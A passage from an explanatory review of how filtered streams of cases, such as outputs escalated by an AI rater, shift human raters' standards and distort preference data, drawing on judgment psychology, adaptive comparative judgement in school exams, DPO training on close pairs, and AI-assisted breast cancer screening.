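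The blood-cell study also describes how filtering makes abnormal cells more common in the samples that people see at many large hospitals. An automated analyser screens the samples first, a technologist sees a selection with a higher proportion of abnormal cells, and a pathologist sees one with a higher proportion still. Similarly, if an AI rater escalates outputs that look suspicious, the people who review them will see many faults and, without feedback, may become too tolerant.

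Most raters also get delayed or partial feedback, perhaps a weekly accuracy report or corrections on a few test items. Lyu and colleagues note that the effects of such feedback are unknown. If the "correct" answer is whatever most other raters chose, feedback may not restore the original standard at all, because those raters have been judging the same filtered stream.

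## Does choosing between two outputs avoid the problem?

A forced choice between two answers avoids the problem when filtering changes only how a rater uses a scale. Absolute ratings and yes-or-no verdicts depend on a standard that can shift, but a rater who has become harsher is harsher on both answers, so the better one should still win. This reasoning doesn't cover ratings of how much better one answer is, and it can fail when the answers differ in several respects.

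### Why a shifted standard cancels

Let rA and rB be the rater's impressions of answers A and B. Suppose a filter leads her to add the same amount, c, to both, or to rescale both with some function f that always gives a better impression a higher value. Then:

(rA + c) − (rB + c) = rA − rB

f(rA) > f(rB) exactly when rA > rB

In the first case the gap stays the same, so the Bradley–Terry probabilities do too. In the second case the gap may grow or shrink, but the same answer wins. Range-frequency theory mostly predicts shifts of the second kind. In the earlier example, a filter lowered one answer's rating from 3.7 to 2.5 and raised the other's from 4.3 to 5.5, which widened the gap but left the same answer ahead.

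The algebra assumes that people compare their impressions of the two items, not the ratings they would have given each one. Mellers and Birnbaum (1982), in *Loci of Contextual Effects in Judgment*, tested this with patterns of 12 to 90 dots. Some students saw these among mostly lighter patterns and others among mostly darker ones. When rating the darkness of single patterns, students in the lighter context rated 12 and 18 dots further apart than 60 and 90 dots, while the reverse was true in the darker context.

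Another 80 students judged pairs of patterns, estimating either the difference in darkness or the ratio. The order of the judged differences was nearly the same in both contexts. If the students had been comparing context-dependent ratings, the order would again have differed between contexts. As in the exam study, context seemed to affect the ratings but not the impressions behind them.

Comparisons also seem to work well for AI outputs. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising lawyers evaluate legal work that a language model had written at three intended levels of quality for each of 30 tasks. The lawyers scored some outputs against detailed checklists and compared others in pairs. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the intended order, the comparisons averaged 0.91 and the checklists 0.15. The comparisons took less than half as long as the checklists.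 However, the experiment did not vary what else the lawyers saw, and Yang and colleagues caution that raters can agree because they respond to the same surface cues.

### Strength ratings and ties

The cancellation argument holds for choosing a winner but not for rating how much better the winner is. Suppose a rater uses a scale from 1 ("B much better") to 7 ("A much better"), with 4 for a tie. Before filtering, A's lead over B in the comparisons she saw was spread evenly from −60 to +60 points of quality. A lead of 8 was about 57% of the way up that range, so range-frequency theory predicts a rating of 1 + 6 × 0.57, or 4.4. If a filter leaves only leads between −10 and +10, the same lead is 90% of the way up, and the predicted rating rises to 6.4. Before filtering, A needed a lead of 48 to get that rating.

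A filter that keeps only close pairs should not change absolute ratings if the full range of quality remains, but it could greatly inflate strength ratings. There is some evidence that people judge differences this way. Mellers and Birnbaum describe an experiment on faculty pay in which Mellers also varied the mix of gaps between salary and merit. People's ratings of unfairness depended on how a gap compared with the other gaps they saw, and an extended version of range-frequency theory could describe the change.

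Developers who record only the winner avoid this inflation. It matters to those who train a reward model to predict how strong a preference is, or who use strength ratings to select data. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember their users, tested its reward model only on pairs that people had marked "much better" one way or the other. If people see one close pair after another, they could mark many small differences "much better", and the same rule would let those pairs in.

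The threshold for calling a tie can move in the same way. If the rater rounds to the nearest whole number, she calls a tie whenever her rating is between 3.5 and 4.5. In the old stream, this range covered leads of up to 10 points in either direction, so she would have called a tie on every pair that now passes the filter. In the filtered stream, it covers leads of less than 2 points. She calls a tie on one pair in six in each stream, so a developer can't detect the change from the tie rate. A developer who discards ties would now keep most of the pairs they used to discard.

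Ties can make up a large share of judgments. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), people marked 39 of 96 pairs of conversations as equally good. Such ties may be informative. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), which compares mathematical proofs written by AI, reports that when two proofs were similar in some respect, both annotators independently recorded a tie. The researchers concluded that ties mostly meant the proofs were close, rather than that the annotators were undecided.

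Some interfaces also let raters choose "both bad". This is an absolute judgment, since the rater must decide whether either answer is good enough, so it should shift with the range and prevalence of faults, like the judgments in earlier sections. Judges also differ in how readily they refuse to choose. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a multilingual evaluation of language models, examined cases where human annotators had found invented content in both answers. People still picked a winner in 53% of these cases, and an AI judge did so in 87%.

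### How existing biases decide close pairs

Banning ties removes the threshold, but the rater then has to pick a winner even when she sees no difference in quality. A slight preference for the longer answer or the one on the left may decide it. A simple model shows how much this depends on the gap between the answers:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ(difference + bias)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The difference is how much better A is, in units of the random variation in the rater's comparisons. The bias is a fixed bonus for A, set to 0.3 in the table.

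| How much better A is | A wins without the bias | A wins with the bias |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2% | 4% |
| −0.2 | 42% | 54% |
| 0 | 50% | 62% |
| 0.2 | 58% | 69% |
| 2 | 98% | 99% |

The bias makes a slightly worse answer usually win, but a much worse answer still wins less than 5% of the time. Filtering out pairs with a clear winner therefore increases the share of choices that the bias changes, even if the bias stays the same.

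When a filter exposes an old bias, the effect is easy to mistake for drift, which is a change in the bias itself. Suppose a rater has a bias of 0.3 towards longer answers, and the longer answer is better in half of the pairs and worse in the other half. If every gap in quality is 2, she picks the longer answer 52% of the time. If a filter leaves only gaps of 0.2, she picks it 62% of the time. Her bias is the same in both cases, but a developer might conclude that filtered work had given her a taste for long answers. If she went back to ordinary pairs, the effect of exposing an old bias would disappear, whereas drift would persist.

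*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes a similar distinction. It defines a "rater state shift" as a systematic, sustained change in the rater caused partly by working conditions. The shift becomes a "confound" when a label reflects it instead of a stable judgment of quality. The paper presents such shifts as plausible and testable but not yet demonstrated. It also notes that shared conditions can make raters' errors correlated. If everyone on a team sees the same filtered stream and drifts in the same direction, adding more raters from that team won't average the error away.

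People seem to have little position bias when they compare AI outputs. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots. The answer labelled A won 49.94% of the time. The *PARIKSHA* researchers repeated a tenth of their comparisons with the answers swapped, and people's verdicts stayed the same more than 90% of the time on average.

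Length and formatting matter more. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which evaluates spoken dialogue systems, reports a length bias of 12.9% in human judges but hardly any position bias. On Compar:IA, Zilinskas and colleagues found that an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11% higher odds of winning, after adjusting for the models and the other features they measured. The odds were 8% higher for the same lead in length and 17% higher for the same lead in variety of vocabulary. An answer ahead by one standard deviation on all three would win about 58% of otherwise even pairs, which is a somewhat smaller bias than the one in the table.

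These associations may not all be biases. Zilinskas and colleagues warn that a longer answer may be more complete. Adjusting the site's rankings for style also did not clearly bring them closer to independent measures of ability. If length is partly a sign of quality, a rater who uses it to choose between answers of similar quality will sometimes be right.

Some AI judges have a much stronger position bias. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* tested four AI judges in 2026, each on 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders. When ties weren't allowed, swapping the order reversed the verdict in 24% of pairs for the most consistent judge and 53% for the least consistent. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023) found that order significantly affected GPT-4's verdicts when the two answers' scores differed by no more than a point, as the model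 above would predict. But order effects don't explain all the trouble AI judges have with hard pairs. *FiRE* (2026), a study of machine translation, describes difficulty and position bias as partly separate problems.

### Weighing one quality against another

So far we have treated quality as a single number. But a rater has to combine qualities such as accuracy and tone, and a filter can change which of them determines her choices. Suppose she gives accuracy four times as much weight as tone. In an unfiltered stream, accuracy will usually determine which answer she picks. If the filter leaves only pairs of equally accurate answers, tone determines every choice, although its weight hasn't changed. A reward model trained only on these choices would learn what tone she likes but nothing about how much accuracy matters to her.

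The filter may also change how much weight she gives each quality, as the earlier experiment on faculty pay suggests. Suppose A is 10 points more accurate than B, B is 20 points friendlier than A, and she judges each advantage as a share of the range she has seen. If she has seen both qualities range from 0 to 100, A's advantage is 0.10 and B's is 0.20, so she picks B. If a filter narrows the range of accuracy she sees to 40 points, A's advantage grows to 0.25 and she picks A. The cancellation argument doesn't apply here because the filter has rescaled accuracy but not friendliness.

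Mellers and Birnbaum's third experiment supports this idea. They asked 157 students to compare the darkness of dot patterns with the size of circles. Context affected the impressions themselves, which it had not done when people compared dots with dots. The same patterns seemed further apart in darkness when the range of dots was narrower.

Evidence from actual choices points to a different mechanism. In *Choice in Context*, Simonson and Tversky varied how much of one quality people had to give up to get more of another. In one experiment, about 100 students first made three choices between gifts that combined cash with coupons for books or CDs. Each extra coupon cost one group about $15 in cash and the other about $5. Both groups then made the same two choices, at $10 per coupon. In the first group, 47% chose the gift with more cash, compared with 73% in the second. The students had a reason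 to choose carefully, since one of them would receive a gift they had picked.

A similar experiment with computers produced a larger effect. When extra memory had been expensive in the earlier choices, 52% of students later chose the computer with more memory, compared with 18% when it had been cheap. This could be sensible, because students can use the earlier prices to judge what counts as a good deal. That explanation is less convincing for the gifts, since people can't learn how much they want a book from earlier offers. In other versions, a single earlier choice produced an effect of similar size.

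Simonson and Tversky doubt that changes in range explain these results. They cite a 1983 study by Huber and Puto, in which the rate of exchange between two qualities affected people's choices but extending the range of a quality had no significant effect.

A filter can easily change how much of one quality raters must give up to get more of another. If an AI rater confidently settles every pair where one answer is much more accurate and only slightly less friendly, the pairs left for a human rater will mostly offer a small gain in accuracy for a large loss of friendliness. After many of these, the more accurate answer in an ordinary pair may look unusually good to her, and she may pick it more often in forced choices than she did before. However, the students in Simonson and Tversky's experiments compared a few simple products in one sitting, so the effect could be much weaker for long texts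 or for raters with months of experience.

### When the ideal moves

More accuracy is always better, but an answer can be too long or too short, and too cautious or too blunt. For qualities like length and caution, people prefer answers close to an ideal, and that ideal can move towards what they have been seeing. Suppose a rater's ideal length is 200 words, and she compares answers of 180 and 280 words that are otherwise equal. She picks the shorter one because it is 20 words from her ideal and the longer one is 80. If a filter removes most short answers and her ideal rises to 250 words, the shorter answer is 70 words away and the longer one is 30, so she picks the longer one.

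Wedell and Pettibone (1999), in *Preference and the Contextual Basis of Ideals in Judgment and Choice*, produced such reversals with simple drawings of faces. In their first experiment, about 100 students rated how pleasant the faces looked on a 9-point scale. All the students saw the same seven faces, mixed with seven others whose eyes were very close together for some students and very far apart for the rest. When the other faces had close-set eyes, one of the shared faces scored 7.2, and another with a wider gap between the eyes scored 5.7. When the other faces had wide-set eyes, the first scored 4.8 and the second 7.2.

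A change in how students used the scale can't easily explain this. If both groups had formed the same impressions, one group would have given the higher rating to the face it found less pleasant.

In a second experiment, 120 students picked the most pleasant of three faces. Two were the faces just described. The third had eyes that were either very close together or very far apart, so few people chose it. When its eyes were very close together, 76% of students chose the one with the narrower gap of the other two faces, and 18% chose the one with the wider gap. When its eyes were very far apart, 41% chose the narrower gap and 55% chose the wider one.

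The effect was much smaller when each student saw every kind of face. In a third experiment, 62 students made 96 choices, and changing the extreme face shifted the percentages by only about 10 points on average. Wedell and Pettibone suggest that the full set of faces gave students a stable context, and that some may have tried to be consistent. A rater who still sees answers of all lengths may also have a fairly stable ideal.

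None of these experiments tested exactly what a filter does. In the first, students saw different streams but gave ratings instead of choosing. In the others they chose, but the face that shifted their choices was visible while they made them. The faces were also unfamiliar and meaningless, while most raters already have some idea of how long a good answer should be.

### How stable are choices between AI outputs?

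People sometimes change their choice between the same two outputs even when the mix of comparisons they see stays the same. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. One answer in each pair drew on personal information about them. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). Agreement was 74% for pairs they had first marked "much better" and 59% for pairs they had marked "slightly better".

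The difference between 74% and 59% could easily be due to chance with so few comparisons, though it fits the expectation that close choices are less stable. An AI model had selected the pairs to differ substantially, so people might agree with themselves even less often on a stream of close pairs. The experiment did not change what people saw between the two sessions, so it measured ordinary inconsistency rather than drift caused by filtering.

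Inconsistent choices can still be useful. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that if someone prefers A in 75% of contexts, developers can reasonably treat this as a weak preference and train on it. They worry more about choices that vary systematically with features a model should not learn, such as the order of the answers.

People may also fail to notice when a record of their choices is wrong. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people compared pairs of AI answers and explained their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected, labeled as the one they had chosen. They detected only 9% of the 200 swaps. One participant chose a long explanation of why Lucifer is called the "morning star", then praised the accuracy of the shorter answer they had rejected, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet.

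The original choices may still not have been arbitrary. The page displayed only one answer, so people had to remember which of two unfamiliar texts they had picked, and 40% of them showed some awareness of the swaps. But if raters often miss a complete reversal of a choice they just made, they are unlikely to notice their own preferences changing gradually over several weeks.

Wu also tested how much errors on close pairs could harm a reward model. Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps almost destroyed what the model had learned, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps did much less damage. A real rater's errors on close pairs should be less harmful than this, because even guessing would get about half of those pairs right.

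## What does selecting close pairs do to the results if raters do not change?

A filter that selects close pairs can distort the scores developers calculate from raters' choices, even if raters judge every pair as they did before. The best evidence comes from school assessment, where examiners have long compared pupils' work in pairs. Some of the software they use picks pairs that look close, and it has reported much higher reliability than the judgments justified.

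### Adaptive comparative judgement

In comparative judgement, examiners see two pieces of work at a time and choose the better one. A statistical model, usually Bradley–Terry, turns their choices into a score for each piece. In the adaptive version, software uses the results so far to choose the next pairs. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (Kimbell, 2021) describes how a project at Goldsmiths, University of London, developed this version between 2004 and 2010. In the project's main trial, 28 judges compared 357 portfolios of pupils' design work.

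The software put every portfolio in at least one pair per round. It chose the first round's pairs at random. For the next three rounds, it used the Swiss system from chess tournaments, which awards a point for each win and pairs competitors with equal points. After that, it estimated every portfolio's score at the end of each round and looked for pairs whose scores differed by about 0.67. At that distance, the better portfolio should win about two times in three, and a comparison still provides about 90% of the information that an even pair would.

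The trial ended after 17 rounds. The judges had compared fewer than 6% of the possible pairs, but the reported reliability was 0.95, which is very high for a school examination. This figure is the scale separation reliability (SSR), an estimate of how much of the variation in scores reflects real differences in quality:

SSR = (SD² − MSE) / SD²

SD is the standard deviation of the estimated scores, and MSE is the average of their squared standard errors. In the trial, the SD was almost 3 and the typical error was 0.67, so the SSR was about 1 − 0.67²/3², or 0.95. The formula uses the SD of the estimated scores without testing whether it is inflated. With a typical error of 0.8, for example, the SSR is 0.84 if the SD is 2 and 0.97 if the SD is 4.65. Anything that increases the SD without increasing the errors will raise the SSR, even if the judges are no better at telling good work from bad.

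### Inflated reliability

Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can inflate SSR. They obtained values above 0.8 even from random data, for which an accurate measure of reliability would be close to 0. Alastair Pollitt, who had designed the adaptive method, replied that the simulations were unrealistic.

In *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, Vitello and Bramley (2017) therefore tested the method on real essays from the GCSE, an exam that pupils in England take at 16. One group of examiners compared 150 essays in adaptively chosen pairs, and another compared the same essays in random pairs. *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (Hamilton and Tawn, 2024) gives further details of the data. The table uses the final reliability figures, from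 2019.

| Session | Examiners | Judgments per essay | SD of the scores | SSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive pairs | 18 | 14.4 | 4.65 | 0.97 |
| Random pairs | 16 | 13.3 | 1.77 | 0.72 |

When the researchers combined all the data, including some extra comparisons, the SD was 1.52, so the adaptive session had stretched the scale about threefold. An essay one SD below average should beat an essay one SD above average in about one comparison in 22 on the combined scale, but in only about one in 11,000 on the adaptive scale.

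Most of the examiners from the adaptive session also compared 20 of the essays in an all-play-all format, which let Vitello and Bramley estimate how much the scale had stretched. Correcting for the stretching reduced the SSR from 0.97 to 0.84, still higher than the 0.72 from random pairs. But the random session's scores agreed slightly better with the principal examiner's marks, so adaptive pairing had not produced a visibly more valid scale.

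### How chance wins stretch the scale

Kimbell reasons that if A beats B, B beats C and C beats D, then A would almost certainly beat D, so the software can save work by giving judges closer pairs. But suppose all four pieces are equally good, and each winner won two of three comparisons by luck. The Bradley–Terry model then estimates a gap of 0.69 between neighbours and 2.08 between A and D, which implies that A would beat D 89% of the time, when the true figure is 50%. Comparing A and D directly a few times might expose the mistake, but the software skips that pair because their estimated gap is too large.

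Lucky wins are just as common when pairs are random, but a lucky essay is then compared with essays from the whole range, and those results tend to bring its score back down. Under adaptive pairing, it is compared with other essays that look strong. One of them has to win, and as Hamilton and Tawn explain, the model then gives the winner a very high score for beating a strong essay. In *The Accuracy and Efficiency of a Reference-Based Adaptive Selection Algorithm*, Verhavert, Furlong and Bouwer similarly say that adaptive pairing collects less contradictory evidence. They add that adaptive pairing may do little harm if people need only the ranking, since the stretching mainly affects the distances between scores.

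The problem comes from letting chance results determine later pairs, and closeness alone would not cause it. Hamilton and Tawn show that a given set of results produces the same scores however the pairs were chosen. But adaptive pairing makes extreme sets of results more likely. Enough further comparisons would correct the scores, but most school sessions collect only a dozen or two per essay.

### The revised algorithm

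Digital Assess, the company that ran the software, had meanwhile found a correlation of only 0.64 between two panels' scores for the same set of International Baccalaureate essays, despite an SSR of 0.95. If 95% of the variation in each panel's scores had reflected real quality, the correlation should have been about 0.95. The panels may have valued different qualities, which would explain part of the gap. In two studies of mathematics assessment with the same algorithm, the SSR was about 0.9 and the correlations were 0.86 and 0.87, so the inflation isn't always large.

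Kimbell describes a 2018 follow-up investigation by Rangel-Smith and Lynch. In their simulations, inflation was worst in the first ten rounds and when judges were poor at telling the items apart. They recommended a minimum gap of 1.5 to 2.5 points between paired items, with at least 15 rounds for the smaller gap and 12 for the larger. Bramley told Kimbell that a gap of 1.5 and 15 rounds seemed sensible, but asked whether adaptive pairing was still worth the trouble.

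The question matters because the solution is largely to stop selecting close pairs. At a gap of 1.5, the better item should win 82% of comparisons, and each comparison provides only about 60% of the information in an even pair. At a gap of 2.5, the better item should win 92%, and the information falls to about 28%. Rangel-Smith and Lynch found that with expert judges, adaptive pairing could reach the same true reliability as random pairing ten rounds sooner.

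The product that now uses the algorithm is RM Compare. Its undated company statement, *Fewer Comparisons, Higher Bar*, accepts that the concerns about inflation "were real" and says the company has addressed them. It recommends an SSR of at least 0.8 for important decisions, citing *Comparative judgement as a research tool* (Kinnear, Jones and Davies, 2025). But Kinnear and colleagues derived that threshold from 64 sessions without adaptive pairing, because they regarded adaptive SSRs as inflated. Among their sessions with fewer than 52 comparisons per item, SSRs averaged 0.92 in the 19 adaptive sessions and 0.85 in the 32 non-adaptive ones. These sessions also differed in other ways, so inflation may not explain the whole difference.

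The company also contrasts a new guideline of 10 comparisons per item with an older one of 26 to 37, but the two count different things. The older guideline counted the comparisons each item appears in. The new one, from Kinnear and colleagues, recommends ten times as many comparisons in total as there are items. Since every comparison involves two items, each item appears in about 20.

A recent test of RM Compare shows why a high SSR isn't enough. In *Beyond reliability*, Egelandsdal and Færstad (2026) had nine examiners use it to reassess 107 law exam papers. The SSR was 0.85 in one course and 0.89 in the other. More than 90% of the new grades were within one grade of the originals, but fewer than half matched exactly. Reviews of the papers whose grades changed suggested the examiners often favored structure and readability over deeper legal analysis when comparing papers. The original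 grades are also an imperfect standard, since they usually came from a single examiner.

### Correcting the scores

Another approach keeps the close pairs and changes how the software calculates scores. Hamilton and Tawn tested a correction that treats every essay as having won and lost a tiny fraction of a comparison against every other essay, which weakly connects essays that were never compared. On the adaptive GCSE data, it reduced the SD from 4.65 to 1.91 or 1.43, depending on the strength of the correction. The field's most common correction reduced it only to 3.76. However, the stronger setting also reduced the random session's SD to 1.15, which seems too low, and no single setting is likely to suit every session.

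Hamilton and Tawn prefer to measure the exaggeration by simulation. The software first estimates every essay's score, then simulates many sessions with the same pairing rule, treating those estimates as the true scores. If an essay with a score of 3 averages 4 in the simulated sessions, the exaggeration is about 1, so the corrected score is 2. In their own simulations, this removed nearly all of the bias. They couldn't apply it to the GCSE essays because it requires the exact pairing rule, and the details of that rule were unavailable.

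Verhavert and colleagues instead compare new essays only with a reference set, whose scores they have already fixed using non-adaptive pairs. A lucky win can raise the new essay's score but can't change the scores of the essays it is compared with. They report that this method needs fewer comparisons than non-adaptive pairing and doesn't stretch the scale.

Even with random pairing, the SSR can be too high when raters have different standards, according to *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* (2022). The paper recommends about 41 comparisons per item, roughly three times as many as in the GCSE sessions.

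### Score gaps in reward models

Active preference learning has a similar loop, because earlier labels determine which pairs come next. A lucky win should have a weaker effect there, because a reward model learns general features from many answers instead of estimating each answer's score from a dozen comparisons. A filter based on a fixed AI rater's confidence has no loop like this, because people's choices don't affect which pairs they see next.

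Both kinds of filter can still produce a poor estimate of the distance between good and bad answers. Suppose ten answers are each 0.5 points apart, so the best and worst differ by 4.5, and a developer collects 900 comparisons. If raters compare only neighbours, 100 times each, the standard error of the 4.5-point gap is about 0.6. If they compare the first answer with the fourth, the fourth with the seventh and the seventh with the tenth, 300 times each, it is about 0.26. The second design leaves six answers without a score, so a sensible developer would mix close and distant pairs.

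In many pipelines, AI models label the pairs that aren't close. RLTHF, for example, keeps the language model's labels where that model and the reward model clearly agree. The gap between good and bad answers then depends mostly on machine judgments. If the AI rater confidently prefers polished answers with invented references over plain, correct ones, people may never see those pairs, and their careful labels on the close pairs won't correct the mistake.

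The size of the score gaps also matters when developers train a language model to earn higher scores. Doubling every gap has the same effect as halving the penalty for moving away from the original model, so a stretched scale would let the model move further than the developers intended.

Close pairs also lower the agreement between raters. If the true SD of the GCSE essays is 1.52 and their quality follows a bell curve, two examiners judging independently should agree on about 71% of random pairs, but on only about 55% of pairs that are 0.67 points apart. Examiners who have not changed could therefore produce lower agreement and a higher SSR after a switch to adaptive pairing.

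### Regression to the mean

When people select cases because a measurement was extreme, the next measurement is usually less extreme, because the first was partly due to chance that is unlikely to repeat. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

Suppose each rater has an 80% chance of picking the better answer on every pair in a batch. Two independent raters will disagree on 32% of the pairs. A developer takes those disputed pairs, gives the team extra training and has two raters judge them again. Even if the training changes nothing, the raters will disagree on only 32% of these pairs, so the training will appear to have settled about two-thirds of the disputes.

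Selecting pairs that a machine scores as close has a similar effect. Suppose the true gaps between answers follow a bell curve with an SD of 2, and the machine's estimates have random errors with an SD of 1. Among pairs that the machine scores as exactly even, the true gap still averages about 0.7 points. A second, equally accurate machine would score the two answers about 1.1 points apart on average. A developer who rescored the filtered pairs with a new AI rater might wrongly conclude that it was more decisive than the old one, when only its errors differed. The developer could avoid this mistake by also rescoring a random sample of all the pairs.

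### Training on small-margin pairs

Close pairs may be informative about a gap without necessarily being good training data. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, using direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a language model directly on preference pairs, without a reward model, to make the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The main dataset, UltraFeedback, contains about 61,000 pairs with quality ratings from language models. In about half of them, the two ratings are less than a point apart.

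The researchers first divided the pairs into three groups by the size of this margin and trained a model on 5,000 pairs from each. Larger margins produced better models. Models trained on small-margin pairs learned more slowly and separated chosen from rejected answers less strongly. One suspected cause is that when two answers are very similar, DPO can make both less likely, including the one it is supposed to make more likely.

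Pang and colleagues next applied DPO to the clear pairs, in order from easy to hard, and then trained the model to imitate the chosen answer from each close pair. They varied the margin below which a pair counted as close. The table gives results for LLaMA-3-8B on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which an AI judge compares the model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's.

| Training method | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
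|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | 16.8% | 9.4% |
| Imitation for margins below 0.5 | 36.7% | 14.4% |
| Imitation for margins below 1 | 25.5% | 6.5% |
| Imitation for margins below 1.5 | 2.6% | 3.8% |

The new method worked best when it treated only the closest tenth or so of the pairs as close. When it treated half of them as close, it did much worse than ordinary DPO. Imitating the chosen answers also gave a better length-adjusted win rate than discarding the close pairs. But on Arena-Hard, another set of questions with an AI judge, the new method won only 16.6% of comparisons, compared with 20.4% for ordinary DPO.

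These margins come from language models' ratings, so people may find some of the "close" pairs easy, and the results may differ for pairs that people find hard. But when close pairs helped in this study, they did so as examples of good writing for the model to imitate. Imitation uses only the chosen answer, so if both answers are about equally good, it may hardly matter which one the rater picked. A developer who uses close pairs this way may gain little from paying people to choose between them.

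## What has been measured when people work only on cases a machine passes on?

To isolate the effect of a filtered stream, researchers would have to give comparable people the same cases with the same information, and change only the other cases in the stream. Studies of AI filters usually change something else, such as how much people know about each case or whether they see the AI's opinion. Most of the measurements come from breast cancer screening, experiments in which people learn that an AI has left a decision to them, and fact-checking of AI outputs.

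### The same mammograms in two streams

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used 758 mammograms from ordinary screening at a Swedish hospital between 2010 and 2013. Half of the women received a cancer diagnosis within two years and half stayed healthy. In the original screening, two radiologists read each mammogram, and if either flagged it, two radiologists discussed whether to recall the woman for more tests. Three other radiologists later repeated this procedure on only these 758 mammograms, first without AI and then, at least six weeks later, with an AI's scores and marks on the images.

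| Reading | Women with cancer recalled | Healthy women recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 2% |
| Study, without AI | 81% | 33% |
| Study, with AI | 75% | 14% |

The original radiologists correctly cleared 373 of the 379 healthy women, or 98%. (The abstract misprints the count as 323.)

Because the images were the same, harder cases can't explain the difference between the first two rows. Nobody told the study radiologists how common cancer was, but Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists gradually noticed and became more willing to recall patients. The earlier prevalence studies would predict a shift in this direction.

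However, a shifted criterion can explain only a small part of the false alarms. The original figures imply a d′ of about 2.4. If only the criterion had moved, radiologists who caught 81% of the cancers would have recalled about 6% of the healthy women. The study radiologists recalled 33%, and their d′ was about 1.3, so they were also much worse at telling women with cancer from healthy women.

Missing information is a likely reason. The original radiologists knew about past biopsies and any symptoms the women had reported. The study radiologists had none of this information and couldn't look at earlier mammograms. In a Scottish study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026), specialists often relied on earlier images to dismiss cases an AI had flagged. They reviewed 1,345 mammograms that the AI had flagged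 but routine reading had not recalled. They dismissed 1,290 of them, 54% of those because earlier images showed no notable change.

Missing information wouldn't normally help radiologists find more cancers, though, so they probably did become more willing to recall. The stream may have caused this, but they may also have recalled more readily because a false alarm in a study sends no healthy woman for tests. Two of the three radiologists also co-wrote the paper. The experiment therefore supports a shift in the expected direction but doesn't show how much of it the stream caused.

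When the radiologists could see the AI's output, they recalled far fewer healthy women and somewhat fewer women with cancer. They missed 39 cancers they had caught without AI and caught 16 they had missed without it. The AI's threshold came from ordinary screening, so the high share of cancers in the study did not affect it. If a pipeline sends people a high share of faulty cases but also shows them the AI's verdicts, the verdicts could partly offset the effect of seeing so many faults.

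The mammograms in this experiment were selected at random, whereas the Scottish specialists reviewed cases an AI had selected. They found 11 cancers among 1,345 women, or 0.8%, compared with about 1% in routine screening, because the routine readers had already recalled most of the women with cancer. Outputs that a machine flags as suspicious can likewise contain few real faults if someone has already removed the obvious ones. The specialists recalled 4.1% of the women they reviewed, close to the routine rate of 4.5%. But nobody read the same images in an ordinary stream at the same time, so the similar recall rates don't show that the specialists' standards stayed the same.

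### Why recall rates can hide a shift

Recall rates hardly change on average when screening programmes introduce AI, though one might expect them to rise if filtering made radiologists much readier to recall women. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) combined six comparisons of reading with and without AI. The recall rate with AI was 0.95 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 1.12). The rate fell by about a fifth in a Danish programme and an American practice, rose by 13% in a Spanish programme, and changed little in the other three.

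*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) grouped 13 studies by how they used AI. Recall fell by 11% when the AI sorted mammograms before people read them. It rose by 12% when the AI replaced one of two readers, although that increase could be due to chance. The average change across all the studies was zero.

Most of these 13 studies were simulations that combined an AI's scores with decisions radiologists had made years earlier on an ordinary stream of mammograms, so they can't show any change in how radiologists read. Of the six studies that tested sorting, only MASAI, a large Swedish trial, had radiologists read mammograms that an AI had already sorted.

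The simulations are still useful, because they show how much recall can change when the people don't. In a Turkish programme, radiologists had recalled 6.3% of women. Using the same women, the same AI and the same recorded readings, researchers simulated three rules:

| Rule | Women recalled |
|---|---|
| Recall if either the AI or one radiologist is suspicious | 6.1% |
| Have a second radiologist check anything that either one flags | 5.9% |
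| AI clears low scores and recalls high ones, and one radiologist reads the rest | 4.5% |

The AI's threshold also affects the recall rate. In a Danish simulation where an AI replaced the second reader, the recall rate was 2.7% at one threshold and 3.4% at a slightly lower one. Ciurescu and colleagues describe a British region where the vendor's threshold led to a recall rate of 48%, which fell to 13% after local adjustment. A moderate shift in the radiologists' standards would be easy to miss among changes this large.

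A filtering rule can remove exactly as many recalls as a shift in radiologists' standards adds, so the overall recall rate doesn't change. Suppose radiologists used to recall 280 women out of 10,000. An AI now clears 5,000 of the mammograms, including those of 60 women the radiologists would have recalled. If their standards stayed the same, they would recall 220 women from the remaining 5,000. If they become readier to recall and the number rises to 280, the programme's recall rate is still 2.8%, even though they recall 27% more women than they would have before from the same 5,000 mammograms.

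Shifts in opposite directions can also cancel out in the total. In MASAI, the AI gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each mammogram scored 1 to 9, and two read each one scored 10. Suppose that radiologists reading unsorted mammograms would recall 100 of 1,000 high-risk women and 180 of 9,000 low-risk women. If sorting made them more willing to recall high-risk women and less willing to recall low-risk women, they might recall 150 and 130 instead, and the total would still be 280.

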